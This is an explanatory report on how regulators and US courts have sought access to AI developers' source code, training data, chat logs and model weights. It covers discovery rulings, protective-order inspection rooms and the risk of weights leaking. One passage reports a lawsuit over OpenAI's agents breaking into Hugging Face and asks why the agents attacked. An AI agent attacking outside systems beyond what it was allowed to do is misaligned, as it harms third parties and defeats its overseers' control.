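The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates American futures markets, where computer programs place many of the orders. In November 2015 it proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), which would have required trading firms to keep a repository of their source code and a history of every change. The CFTC and the Justice Department could have inspected the code as they would ordinary business records. They would not have needed a subpoena, a legal demand that the recipient can challenge in court.

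The agency wanted the code so that it could investigate after a program disrupted the market. Trading records show which orders a program sent, but may not show why.

Firms replied that their code contained their future trading strategies as well as a record of past ones. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a CFTC commissioner, argued that the proposal took away an important legal protection. He also doubted that the agency could keep the code safe when hackers had recently broken into other federal systems. A competitor with a stolen copy could imitate a strategy, and might also predict the program's orders and trade ahead of them.

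Timothy Massad, the CFTC's chairman, answered that the agency had no plan to collect code routinely and would keep anything it obtained confidential. The firms would hold the repositories. This reasonably addressed the fear of a government vault like Nevada's, but it did not settle how the agency would protect any code it obtained.

In November 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise: its staff would need either a subpoena or a "special call" approved by a vote of the commissioners to obtain source code. Giancarlo still objected, because a vote inside the agency would not give a firm the same chance to challenge the demand. The CFTC withdrew the proposed rule in June 2020. The principles it adopted in its place that December made exchanges responsible for limiting disruption from electronic trading. They gave the agency no new access to source code, though it can still use a subpoena.

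Regulation AT never took effect, so nobody used its power to inspect source code and no code could leak through it. The dispute is evidence of what firms feared, but not of what would have happened if the rule had taken effect.

### What a thief could do with a copy

These cases are a good guide to how inspections go wrong. Staff can abuse their access, companies can leave things out, and experts can miss faults in code they have read. The cases are of little use for estimating how much damage a leak of model weights would do.

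| Stolen material | What a thief could do with it | What the owner could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Slot-machine code | Look for ways to cheat machines already in casinos | Replace the program in every machine |
| Engine software | Copy methods, or alter cars that already use it | Update the cars, though buyers already have compiled copies |
| Infusion pump code | Look for flaws in pumps that hospitals use | Update or recall the pumps |
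| Trading code | Copy a strategy or anticipate its orders | Change the strategy or stop using it |
| Model weights | Run the model, retrain it and pass it on | Nothing that affects the thief's copy |

A thief who wanted to sell slot-machine code as a product would need machines to run it on, casinos willing to install them and, in Nevada, a manufacturer's licence. Most of the danger is that someone will use the code to exploit machines its owner has already sold, and the owner can end that danger by replacing the software. After the Game King fraud, IGT told casinos to switch off the Double Up feature while it prepared new programs. Stolen model weights, by contrast, work as a product by themselves, and updating the original model does not change the stolen copy.

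Trading code is the closest match to AI model weights because a rival could make money from it directly. Even so, the rival would need market data, fast connections and capital, and a strategy often stops working once others copy it. A stolen model also falls behind newer ones, but it keeps the abilities it had when it was stolen.

No outside theft from Nevada's code vault is publicly known, but that is limited evidence that a similar vault could protect model weights. Few well-funded attackers had much reason to steal slot-machine programs. Harris's slot scheme produced $42,000 in known winnings, while a frontier model could interest a foreign intelligence service.

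Toyota's locked room is therefore a better precedent for AI than Nevada's vault, provided the room is located where the developer already has the chips to run the model.

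## When do courts order a developer to open its code, data or models?

US courts have ordered AI developers to give their opponents training data and users' conversations, and have let lawyers read source code. To get such an order, the opponent must show that the material bears on the case and is worth the cost and risk of disclosing it. A judge refused when xAI, a competitor, asked for OpenAI's source code. No court order for the weights of a large language model is publicly known, though recent copyright rulings in Europe give claimants a reason to ask for them.

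### Relevance, then proportionality

If one side in a US federal lawsuit refuses a request for documents or data during discovery, the other can ask the judge to order it to comply. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the material to be relevant to a claim or defence and the request to be proportional to the needs of the case.

Relevance is fairly easy to show, and a document does not have to prove anything by itself to be relevant. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued Meta over the books it had used to train its Llama models. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that plaintiffs need not prove their case to obtain discovery. The authors could not have proved what was in Meta's datasets without seeing them.

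Proportionality is harder to predict because the judge weighs six factors. A trade secret is not exempt from discovery, but the harm from disclosing it counts as part of the burden. Nobody knows how a judge would apply the six factors to a request for a frontier model's weights, but the likely arguments are predictable.

| Factor in Rule 26 | For access to the weights | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the issues | The model may have caused serious harm | The dispute is an ordinary commercial one |
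| Amount of money at stake | Claims can run to billions of dollars | Many claims are small beside the model's value |
| Each side's access to the information | Only the developer has the weights | Customers can already test the model |
| Each side's resources | The developer can afford to host an examination | The plaintiff may lack the hardware to run a copy |
| Importance of the evidence | The case turns on what the model contains | Outputs or documents would answer the question |
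| Burden against benefit | The weights can stay on the developer's machines | Nobody can recall a leaked copy |

### xAI's request for OpenAI's source code

In an order of 22 January in *X Corp. and X.AI LLC v. Apple Inc., et al* (2026), a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas applied both parts of the test to source code. Elon Musk's companies X and xAI had sued Apple and OpenAI, alleging that their deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system unlawfully shut out rivals such as xAI's Grok. xAI said it needed OpenAI's source code to rebut Apple and OpenAI if they argued that adding Grok was not technically feasible, and to establish whether an iPhone could work with several companies' AI products at once.

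OpenAI answered that its source code was irrelevant to these questions. It had already handed over technical information on how the relevant APIs worked. It also offered to agree either that neither side would use proprietary source code as evidence, or that neither would argue that source code made the integration infeasible. xAI accepted neither offer.

Magistrate Judge Hal Ray refused to order production of the code. He found that it was not relevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok, and that the request would have failed on proportionality anyway. He would require any party seeking information this sensitive to show first that it had tried to get what it needed from other evidence. xAI had not shown this, and it still had plenty of time to look for other evidence.

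Ray's rule covers any "sensitive, confidential information", so it would presumably also apply to weights. It does not bind other courts, and he gave it only as a second reason for a result he had already reached. His 13 May order in *X Corp. and X.AI LLC v. Apple Inc., et al* (2026) gave 31 July as the end of discovery and required xAI to search Musk's email accounts at Tesla and SpaceX, but did not revisit the source code.

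Other developers could make offers like OpenAI's. A company can sometimes make a secret irrelevant by conceding the point that the secret would help to prove. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) suggests a related option, in which the developer keeps the material but the judge or jury may assume that it would have hurt the developer's case.

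### Access in the copyright suits

Copyright plaintiffs have done much better than xAI because training data is central to their claims. If an author says a company copied a book to train a model, the company's copy of the book is the most direct evidence.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other newspapers brought similar suits. In 2024 the court let the plaintiffs inspect ChatGPT's source code, but only in a secure room with no internet connection, according to *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise.

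OpenAI set up two virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a larger one) on which the newspapers' lawyers could search the training data for the newspapers' articles. This kept both the data and the plaintiffs' work under OpenAI's control. On 14 November 2024, after the plaintiffs had spent more than 150 hours searching, their programs and search results disappeared from one of the machines. The newspapers said that OpenAI's engineers had erased them, while OpenAI blamed the way the plaintiffs had used the system. Cen and colleagues recount that OpenAI recovered much of the lost data but not the file names or folder structure, so the plaintiffs could no longer use it to trace where their articles had been used.

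The plaintiffs then sent OpenAI nearly 500 million requests to admit particular facts, which OpenAI called unreasonable. The two sides eventually agreed on a search, which OpenAI would help run, for the newspapers' web addresses and six-word sequences from their articles. The search misses paraphrased articles on other websites because neither the address nor the wording matches.

Authors in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a separate suit in California, got all of "English Colang", a dataset OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. OpenAI had already produced two other datasets that allegedly contained pirated books. It offered only the English Colang documents of 20,000 words or more, arguing that producing the whole dataset would be burdensome and would expose the data on a less secure system.

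On 27 January 2025 the judge ordered OpenAI to produce the whole dataset in its original form, but took OpenAI's security objection seriously and told the parties to file an updated security protocol. Debevoise reports that the protocol and the dataset's size and technical details are under seal, so outsiders cannot check whether the plaintiffs' lawyers had to protect the data as well as OpenAI did. Of these orders, this one is closest to a demand for weights, because OpenAI had to give its opponents a large and valuable file and objected specifically to the security of the system that would hold it.

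Judges have set limits in other cases. In *Kadrey*, the court ordered Meta to produce the datasets it used to fine-tune its models on questions about intellectual property. The court refused to make Meta produce the raw data behind them, relying on a technical paper in which Meta called that data "massive compared to the datasets actually used".

Artists suing the image company Midjourney wanted every dataset it had trained on. In June 2025 a judge limited them to those from LAION, which publishes image datasets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Midjourney May Withhold Some Datasets Used to Train AI* (2025). The artists had said in their complaint that the LAION data contained their pictures. They argued that other datasets might also contain registered works, but the judge wrote in the *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* order that this put "the cart before the horse".

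Two other rulings distinguished more finely between kinds of material. In September 2025 a judge ordered Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata of two collections of pirated books, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026). In a suit by Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster, the AI search company Perplexity had to produce one more snapshot of its retrieval system, which finds documents for the model to draw on. It also had to let the plaintiffs inspect six more months of other data, rather than the ten they wanted, but could keep that data on its own systems (ACEDS's *The AI Company Is the Evidence Now*).

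### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The largest known order for user data came in the New York litigation, which by then also included authors' suits against OpenAI. In July 2025 the plaintiffs asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversation logs to see how often the model reproduced their work and how people used it. OpenAI proposed 20 million instead, with personal details removed, and the plaintiffs agreed to start with that.

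In October OpenAI changed its offer, proposing to search the 20 million logs itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. The plaintiffs asked for the full sample, and on 7 November Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce it. She found that conversations unrelated to the newspapers could still matter because OpenAI's fair use defence depended on what the model did in general.

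According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, Wang relied on three safeguards for users' privacy: the small size of the sample, the removal of personal details and a protective order limiting what the plaintiffs could do with the logs. The sample was about a thousandth or less of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI keeps. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025), OpenAI failed to explain how users' privacy was at risk given the protective order.

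District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had argued that Wang should have chosen the least burdensome way to provide the evidence, but Stein found no authority requiring this. His decision is in tension with Ray's rule in Texas, decided the same month. Much of the difference is explained by the facts: the logs were central to the copyright case and OpenAI had itself suggested the sample, while xAI wanted a competitor's code for a side issue that it could investigate in other ways.

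In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a further 88 million logs, from before it added a filter to stop its model repeating protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). The logs help the plaintiffs because they show what the model produced without the filter. Wang also called for a protocol to remove personal details (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026)).

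Besides exposing users' private conversations, a thief who took the logs might use them to train an imitation of ChatGPT, which the lawyers have no right to do. If each conversation contains 500 tokens of ChatGPT's answers, 20 million conversations contain 10 billion tokens, 100 times the amount in the earlier example of training an imitation model.

Litigation can also lead a developer to store more sensitive data. In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. That duty ended for most new logs on 26 September, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved.

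Ray's approach of trying less sensitive evidence first works only if the developer provides that evidence properly. In her March order, Wang found that the witness OpenAI chose to speak for it was not sufficiently prepared, and that a pattern of objections had frustrated the questioning. In *Kadrey*, Meta's witness testified that the company could not find evidence of what it had downloaded from a pirate library, but logs of such downloads turned up later. The plaintiffs learned of another internal database only because a document contained a link to it. A judge who has seen this happen may be more willing to order direct access.

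### Has any court ordered a developer to produce weights?

No court is publicly known to have ordered a developer to disclose the weights of a large language model. Published accounts of the main lawsuits also don't describe any order that let a developer's opponents run its model as part of an inspection.

Cen and colleagues list what the plaintiffs requested and received in the New York Times and *Kadrey* cases, and neither list includes weights. This is only modest evidence that the plaintiffs neither requested nor received them, because the entry for the Times also omits the source code that its lawyers could inspect. Cen and colleagues warn that orders about evidence are often buried deep in court dockets and poorly indexed, so an order for weights could exist unnoticed.

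Courts have dealt with the weights of much simpler systems. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, people with developmental disabilities sued Idaho's health department over a formula that set their budgets for care. The formula worked roughly like this:

budget = constant + (weight 1 × answer 1) + (weight 2 × answer 2) + …

The court ordered full access, and the state produced the weights, the constant and the data behind them. These are weights in the same technical sense as a language model's, but a formula like this could fit in an email and would be of little use to a thief. The case shows that US law has no special rule against producing a model's weights, though it leaves open how a judge would treat a file worth billions of dollars.

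Criminal courts, which apply different rules, have usually protected secret software. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld a sentence that drew on COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, although the defendant could not learn how it weighted each factor. Cen and colleagues found 24 cases in which defendants sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence, and courts refused in 21 of them. A New Jersey court that did order access in 2021 pointed to a similar program, FST. Experts who read FST's code had found a flaw that its documentation did not reveal.

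Cen and colleagues propose a test for future disputes. A judge would first ask whether the plaintiff could prove the claim with existing access, and whether access equal to the developer's would be enough to prove it. The judge would then compare two ratios:

benefit of the requested access ÷ its risk ≥ benefit of the minimum access ÷ its risk

The "minimum access" is whatever the plaintiff needs to reproduce the basic elements of the claim. In a copyright case, that might be the ability to prompt the relevant models. If the request passes, the developer can still offer a safer alternative that serves the same purpose. Cen and colleagues think a request for weights would probably fail this test, because access to them would add little benefit and much greater risk.

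Security can determine whether a request passes this test. Suppose prompt access is worth $1 million to the plaintiff and carries an expected loss of $100,000, a ratio of 10. Access to the weights is worth $2 million to the plaintiff, but a leak would cost the developer $1 billion. If the chance of a leak is 1%, the expected loss is $10 million and the ratio is 0.2. If the examination takes place on the developer's machines and the chance falls to 0.01%, the expected loss is $100,000 and the ratio is 20, so the request passes. Courts don't have to use this test, but a judge weighing proportionality under Rule 26 faces much the same calculation.

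### Does a model contain copies of its training data?

Weights would be most useful as evidence in a case about whether a model contains copyrighted works. If it does, the weights may be an illegal copy, and a company could be liable for distributing them even if the model was trained abroad. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions about whether a model contains such works.

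In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its pictures. The High Court in London rejected the claim on 4 November because the model's weights did not store or reproduce the pictures. Getty had already dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that any took place in Britain. Getty later got permission to appeal the ruling on copies.

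A week later, in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of German song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and songwriters, had shown that ChatGPT repeated the lyrics in response to simple prompts. OpenAI's appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de.

The Munich court took the same view of music in July 2026, when GEMA won most of its case against the AI music company Suno over six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still contains the picture or song. That ruling is not final either.

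The two courts had different evidence as well as different laws. A model that repeats a lyric must have stored it in some form, but Getty had no comparable proof that Stable Diffusion had memorised the disputed photographs. The German cases also show that a claimant can win without access to the weights, since GEMA relied on the models' outputs.

Deeper access would help where a model has memorised a text but seldom repeats it. Suppose a model gives each correct next token in a 50-token passage a probability of 80%. The chance that it produces the whole passage is 0.8⁵⁰, or about one in 70,000. An examiner who sees only outputs would probably give up long before the passage appeared. An examiner with grey-box access, who can see token probabilities but has no copy of the weights, could calculate that chance by running the passage through the model once. For an unusual text, one in 70,000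 is far too high to be a coincidence.

Cen and colleagues describe another test that needs access to old models. If a version released before an article was published cannot reproduce the article, but a similar version released afterwards can, the later version probably learned from it. The developer may have retired the older version and may say that running it again would cost too much. The plaintiff could then plausibly ask for the old weights. A judge could order the developer to preserve the weights and run the test, or could accept a search of the training data instead.

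### When the plaintiff is a state

State governments also began suing OpenAI in 2026. Florida sued in June, and eight other states followed in October, alleging that the company had falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, Tech Policy Press reported. California sued in November over the summer's break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the Los Angeles Times.

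A state that sues has to request evidence and justify the request to a judge, just as a newspaper that sues does, whereas a regulator can have the power to demand access on its own authority. In a state court, that state's discovery rules apply instead of Rule 26. The evidence goes to the attorney general's office and its experts, so its safety depends partly on how secure the government's computers are.

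Internal test results, complaints and chat logs would probably answer most questions about what OpenAI knew of the risks to children. In the California case, an expert might need to run the same version of the model in the same conditions to find out why the agents attacked Hugging Face and whether better safeguards would have stopped them, because a later version could behave differently. That is a stronger reason for access to a particular model than xAI had for access to OpenAI's code, but the expert could run those tests on OpenAI's own machines.

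## How does a protective order work, and does it fit model weights?

A protective order is a court order that limits who may see evidence produced in a lawsuit, where they may see it and what they may use it for. In AI cases the strictest rules usually cover source code, which lawyers and experts read on an offline computer in a secure room. Those rules suit text that people read and quote a few pages at a time, but they fit weights badly. An expert has to run a large model to learn much from it, and the main penalties apply only after a leak. No protective order in an AI case is publicly known to name weights.

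Lawyers for the two sides normally negotiate the protective order and ask the judge to sign it. The company that hands over evidence then sorts it into tiers. The lowest, "confidential", covers ordinary business papers. "Attorneys' eyes only" keeps evidence from most or all of the opposing company's staff and limits it mainly to outside lawyers and experts. Source code often has a third tier, with physical controls.

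Two texts from 2025, both of which began as proposals, show those controls in detail. The first comes from a New York case in which authors including John Grisham and George R.R. Martin are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. Lawyers for all sides signed the *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) on 18 March. It appears to have taken effect despite its title, because the filed copy ends with a "so ordered" entry for Magistrate Judge Ona Wang dated 19 March.

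In San Francisco, Andrea Bartz and other authors sued Anthropic over pirated books. The two sides filed the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data* (2025) on 11 February, and their later *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026) confirms that the court entered this protocol. Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

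### A day in the inspection room

Suppose the New York authors hire a software engineer to read the code OpenAI uses to prepare its training data. At least five business days before the visit, their lawyers tell OpenAI when it will happen and who will attend. The visit takes place at OpenAI's offices, its outside lawyers' offices or another place both sides accept, normally between 8:30 a.m. and 6 p.m. on a weekday.

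The engineer leaves phones, laptops, cameras and flash drives in secure storage outside the room. A computer in the room holds the code in searchable form and isn't connected to the internet or any other machine. If the engineer wants a particular analysis program, the lawyers must supply it seven days ahead, and OpenAI installs it unless it reasonably objects.

OpenAI's staff may watch only from outside the room, and only to check that nobody records, copies or transmits the code. This also protects the authors, because a developer that could see which files an expert was reading might work out the argument the expert was preparing. The engineer can type notes on an offline computer, including the names of functions and variables but no lines of code. At the end of the inspection day, the engineer copies the notes onto a drive under OpenAI's supervision.

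To get paper copies of code, the engineer puts the passages in a folder and lists their file names and line numbers. OpenAI has five business days to supply three copies of any passages it does not object to. The number of printouts must be reasonable, and none may contain more than 50 consecutive pages of code. The authors' side must lock up the pages and keep a list of everyone who has inspected the code.

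Nobody may send the code over a network. It may travel only by hand or by FedEx or a similarly reliable courier. It can travel on a DVD or flash drive only when a court hearing or deposition (a witness's sworn questioning before trial) requires it. Besides the outside lawyers, only three outside experts may see the code, but an expert's support staff appear to count as part of the same expert, so more than three people could have access.

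The Bartz protocol had stricter rules for entry. Anthropic chose the location, and everyone who entered had to show government photo identification and sign a daily log with their arrival and departure times. The rules for taking material out were looser. "Printing" meant receiving an electronic file with numbered pages, and the plaintiffs' experts could use a program to select the material automatically. The protocol set no page limit, but Anthropic could object that a request was excessive, and it was then up to the plaintiffs to take the dispute to the judge.

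Both texts resemble the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*, a template for cases involving trade secrets. EDRM's *Unicorn Rejects AI Protective Confidentiality Order* (2026) dates the template to February 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The template's section on source code is optional.

| | OpenAI order | Bartz protocol | Model order |
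|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | No network of any kind | No internet; no link to unauthorised machines | No internet or link to other computers |
| Notice | Five business days | Five business days, after the first visit | No fixed period |
| Phones and drives | Banned from the room | Banned from the room | No express ban, but no copying onto any device |
| Record of visitors | The inspecting side keeps a log | Daily sign-in, with photo identification | The inspecting side keeps a record |
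| Taking material out | On paper, up to 50 consecutive pages | "Reasonable portions", as electronic files | "Limited portions", on paper only |
| Outside experts | Three | No fixed number | No fixed number, but the developer can object to each |

Other courts have used the same basic arrangement. In 2024, a federal magistrate judge in California adopted a protocol that put OpenAI's training data on an isolated computer in a secure room, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024).

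A judge can also relax the terms later. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz scores discovery victory v. Anthropic* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Judge William Alsup let the Bartz plaintiffs use external devices to work on Anthropic's datasets away from its premises, because they needed to compile a list of the books covered by the case before trial. The loss from a leak would have been modest, since pirate libraries were already distributing those books, but the ruling shows that a judge can loosen controls a developer negotiated five months earlier so that plaintiffs can meet a deadline.

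### Fifty pages and two terabytes

A densely printed page holds about 4,000 characters, so 50 pages hold about 200 kilobytes. A 50-page limit is sensible for ordinary software. Toyota's engine software, which NASA examined, ran to more than 280,000 lines. At 50 lines a page, it would fill more than 5,600 pages, so a 50-page printout would contain less than 1% of it.

For the two-terabyte example model, the sum is:

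2 trillion bytes ÷ 200,000 bytes per printout = 10 million printouts

That makes 500 million pages, a stack about 50 kilometres high, even if one printed character could stand for each byte, so stealing a frontier model on paper is impractical.

One portable drive can hold the whole weights file. The OpenAI order allows drives for trips to hearings and depositions, and it sets no limit on their capacity. It doesn't allow anyone to copy everything in the room onto a drive, but that rule works only if people obey it. The page limit also restrains someone who means to cheat, because printing is so slow. If a judge decided that an expert needed the complete weights outside the room, the court would have to drop the page limit and rely on the honesty and security of whoever held the drive.

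The page limit also does little to protect a developer's methods, since an important method might fit on a single page of code or in an expert's memory.

A printout of weights would be almost useless as evidence. At two bytes per weight, 50 pages would hold 100,000 of the example model's trillion weights, with no comments or names to explain them. To test whether the model has memorised a novel, the expert has to run it, and a standalone review computer is not built for that. The OpenAI order requires a machine comparable to those OpenAI's staff normally use for source code work. The Bartz protocol provided for the programming language Python and four add-on packages for handling tables, text and statistics.

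The example model fills 25 AI chips, and servers commonly hold eight, so the expert would need four servers constantly exchanging data. Read literally, the OpenAI order would rule this out, because it forbids connecting the review computer even to a local network. A closed network of four servers with no outside connection would be just as safe as a single isolated computer, and the wording in *Bartz* would permit one, because it forbids links only to unauthorised machines. Newer servers with larger chips might hold the whole model in one machine, but a law firm would be unlikely to have one.

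### Are weights "source code"?

The OpenAI order applies its offline computer requirement, page limit, courier rule and cap of three experts only to material labeled "source code". If weights do not qualify, they would have weaker protection than ordinary code, despite being the most valuable file in the case. OpenAI could mark them attorneys' eyes only, but the order would then let the other side's lawyers keep them on their own systems and share them with any number of qualifying experts and with litigation contractors who needed them.

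The order's definition, taken from the model order, covers computer code, comments, revision histories, formulas, engineering specifications and schematics that "define or otherwise describe in detail the algorithms or structure of software". A developer would argue that a trained model is a very long formula and that the weights are its numbers. An opponent could reply that engineers write everything on the list to instruct a machine or explain a design, while training produces weights automatically. The developer seems more likely to win, because the definition also requires a substantial risk of serious harm from disclosure, which is easy to show for weights.

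A dispute in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the artists' suit over image generators, gives that reading some support. The artists wanted to define source code as human-readable instructions, which would have excluded weights. The companies wanted the broader definition in the model order, and Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros chose it in her *Order on ESI Protocol; Protective Order; Deposition Protocol* (2025), reasoning that specifications and formulas may be as sensitive as the code they describe.

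But nobody had asked the judge about weights. The same order left "Model Data" for the two sides to discuss, given its "size, structure and format", without defining the term or requiring the companies to produce any. The term would naturally include weights. No other known order in an AI case comes as close to naming them, although others may be sealed, like the security protocol in *Tremblay*.

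Lawyers can avoid the argument by giving weights their own confidentiality tier. The Bartz protocol already has a separate label for training data, and the OpenAI order leaves training data to a separate protocol.

A developer that wants stricter terms would do well to ask for them only where they matter. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta wanted to keep all protected material inside the United States and limit the plaintiffs to five paper copies of its source code. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused both requests in his *Discovery Order* (2024). He observed that companies often mark every non-public document confidential, so barring them all from leaving the country made no sense. But he said he might accept such a restriction for a "narrowly defined class of documents or information that presented genuine security risks". Model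 weights would fit that description better than almost any other material in a lawsuit.

Lawyers' use of AI creates another gap. The ban on networks should keep OpenAI's source code out of online chatbots, but it does not cover documents in the lower tiers. A lawyer who asks a rival's chatbot to summarise one of those documents sends it to a competitor. Courts have disagreed about what to do. In *Litton v. Roblox*, a May 2026 ruling in a group of suits against video game companies, the court refused to add a ban on putting confidential material into AI tools, according to EDRM. In *Morgan v. V2X*, the court barred tools that train on user input or cannot delete it on request, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk*.

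### Who may enter the room

The two main texts have opposite rules for choosing experts. Under the model order, the side that wants to hire an expert must give the developer the expert's name, CV and current employers, and the name of everyone who has paid the expert for work in the field in the past five years. The developer has 14 days to object. If the dispute reaches a judge, the developer must prove that the risk of harm outweighs the other side's need.

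The OpenAI order lets the authors keep an expert's name secret if their lawyers investigate the expert's background and sign a declaration. The expert must never have worked for OpenAI, or worked for or advised a "direct competitor", which means any company that develops AI models, tools or services to sell or offer to the public. That definition now covers a large part of the software industry. If an expert doesn't meet these conditions, the authors can still name the person and explain why, and OpenAI then has ten days to ask the judge to block the disclosure.

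Academics avoid most of these conflicts, but a ruling in *Andersen* shows that an academic can also be too close to the subject. The artists wanted to use Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago who develops software to protect artists from image generators. His tool Glaze subtly alters a picture so that a model cannot accurately imitate the artist's style. Another, Nightshade, alters pictures so that a model trained on enough of them makes mistakes, such as drawing a leather purse when a user asks for a cow.

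Stability AI, Midjourney and the other defendants objected to Zhao seeing their code or training data because he might use what he learned to damage their products more effectively. The artists replied that he lived on research grants and did not compete for the companies' customers. They added that the material would not help his research, since it would not show him whether a company had detected his altered images.

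Judge Cisneros sided with the companies on 14 July 2025. According to her *Order Granting Defendants' Request Regarding Disclosure to Dr. Zhao* (2025), Zhao was in "functional competition" with them because his tools make their models less reliable. She accepted that Glaze and Nightshade were essentially finished, and she did not suggest that he would deliberately misuse anything. But he had not agreed to stop developing similar tools, and she thought he might not be able to keep what he had read separate from his later work, even if he tried his best.

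Because of the risk, the artists had to show that they needed Zhao in particular. They argued that few experts on image generation were independent of the companies' direct competitors. Cisneros agreed that the pool was small, but found that it included people other than Zhao. Emily Wenger, a former student of Zhao's, had just become an expert in a similar suit against Google, despite Google's objections. Cisneros did not decide whether Wenger would be acceptable in *Andersen*.

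Judge William Orrick upheld the ruling on 29 August in his *Order Denying Relief from Pretrial Order of Magistrate Judge* (2025). He noted that no earlier case had addressed the exact issue. Zhao could still testify, but he could not see anything the companies had properly marked highly confidential, and the artists could ask for more time to find someone else.

The concern about memory is reasonable, and no rule about drives or printouts would solve it. But the ruling puts plaintiffs at a serious disadvantage. A court that combined it with the OpenAI order's test would exclude specialists who have worked in the AI industry and many academics who study how to make models fail. Some of those academics are among the people best able to find out what a model's weights contain. An expert who knows less about attacks poses less risk to the developer but may also miss more.

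### Catching a breach

The OpenAI order allows people to use protected material only for the lawsuit. Within 60 days after the case and any appeals end, everyone who received the material must return or destroy it and certify in writing that they have done so. Lawyers may keep archive copies of court papers, expert reports and their own work, even if these contain protected material. Anyone who wilfully breaks the order risks punishment for contempt of court.

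A court can punish a violation of a protective order only if someone discovers it. In a suit by music publishers over song lyrics, Anthropic suspected that the publishers' law firm was using its confidential documents to prepare new cases. In its *Defendant's Reply in Support of Motion for Clarification of Protective Order* (2025), Anthropic complained that the firm had repeatedly avoided saying directly whether it was doing so. The publishers said they had always complied, and argued that the order let them draw on the material as long as a later complaint did not specifically disclose or rely on it. Anthropic admitted that it could not identify a specific violation, and blamed this on the publishers' refusal to answer.

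Both sides accepted that a lawyer does not have to forget everything learned in a case. That makes it hard to distinguish general experience from deliberate reuse, and a developer would find it even harder to tell whether an engineer had reused a training method from memory.

A hack might also go unreported. Under the OpenAI order, someone who learns that they have disclosed material to the wrong person must immediately tell the owner and try to retrieve every copy. But the order expressly requires reporting a data breach only when it involves personal information such as social security numbers. Hackers do break into law firms, and a firm could argue that the order doesn't require it to report the theft of a developer's code.

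### Apple's licences and Samsung's employees

The best-known failure of a protective order came in Apple's patent suit against Samsung. Apple had handed over its patent licences with Nokia and other companies, marked attorneys' eyes only. In March 2012 Samsung's outside law firm, Quinn Emanuel, put a draft expert report on a file-transfer site that Samsung could use. A junior lawyer was supposed to black out the licence terms but missed some, which dozens of Samsung employees could then read.

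The leak came to light more than a year later. According to a Nokia executive, a Samsung executive recited the terms of Apple's licence during a negotiation with Nokia in June 2013 and said that all information leaks. Magistrate Judge Paul Grewal ordered an investigation. In January 2014 he held Quinn Emanuel responsible for the breach, but he found too little evidence of deliberate misuse to justify harsher sanctions. The firm had to reimburse Apple and Nokia more than $2 million in legal costs.

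One incomplete redaction defeated the order without any hacking, even though Apple had used the right label and Samsung had hired a leading law firm. The court could order repayment of the investigation's cost, but Samsung's employees would still know the numbers. Apple and Nokia at least knew what had leaked, and licence terms matter less once the companies negotiate new ones.

If the file on that site had been a model's weights, anyone who downloaded it could have used the model for more than a year before its owner noticed. The $2 million penalty is less than 3% of GPT-4's reported computing cost. A heavier penalty might make a law firm more careful beforehand. After a leak, a judge can order the firm and its client to delete their copies and certify that they have done so, but has no way to reach a copy held by an unknown person in another country.

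## What happens when the two sides in court are competitors?

When one company accuses a rival of stealing its trade secrets, each side's lawyers may have to read the other's most valuable code. The accuser must show that the rival took or used the secret, and the best proof is often in the rival's files. Judges have ordered self-driving car companies to open their source code to competitors' lawyers and experts. Since October 2026, Apple has won early access to some of OpenAI's documents. No publicly known trade-secret ruling has given a competitor a language model's weights. No court is known to have found that a company sued an AI developer just to look inside it, although defendants often make that accusation.

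### Why proof of theft needs both companies' code

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, the plaintiff must show that it owned such a secret and that the defendant improperly acquired, disclosed or used it. A download log may prove that a departing engineer took a file, but it can't show whether the new employer used its contents in a product.

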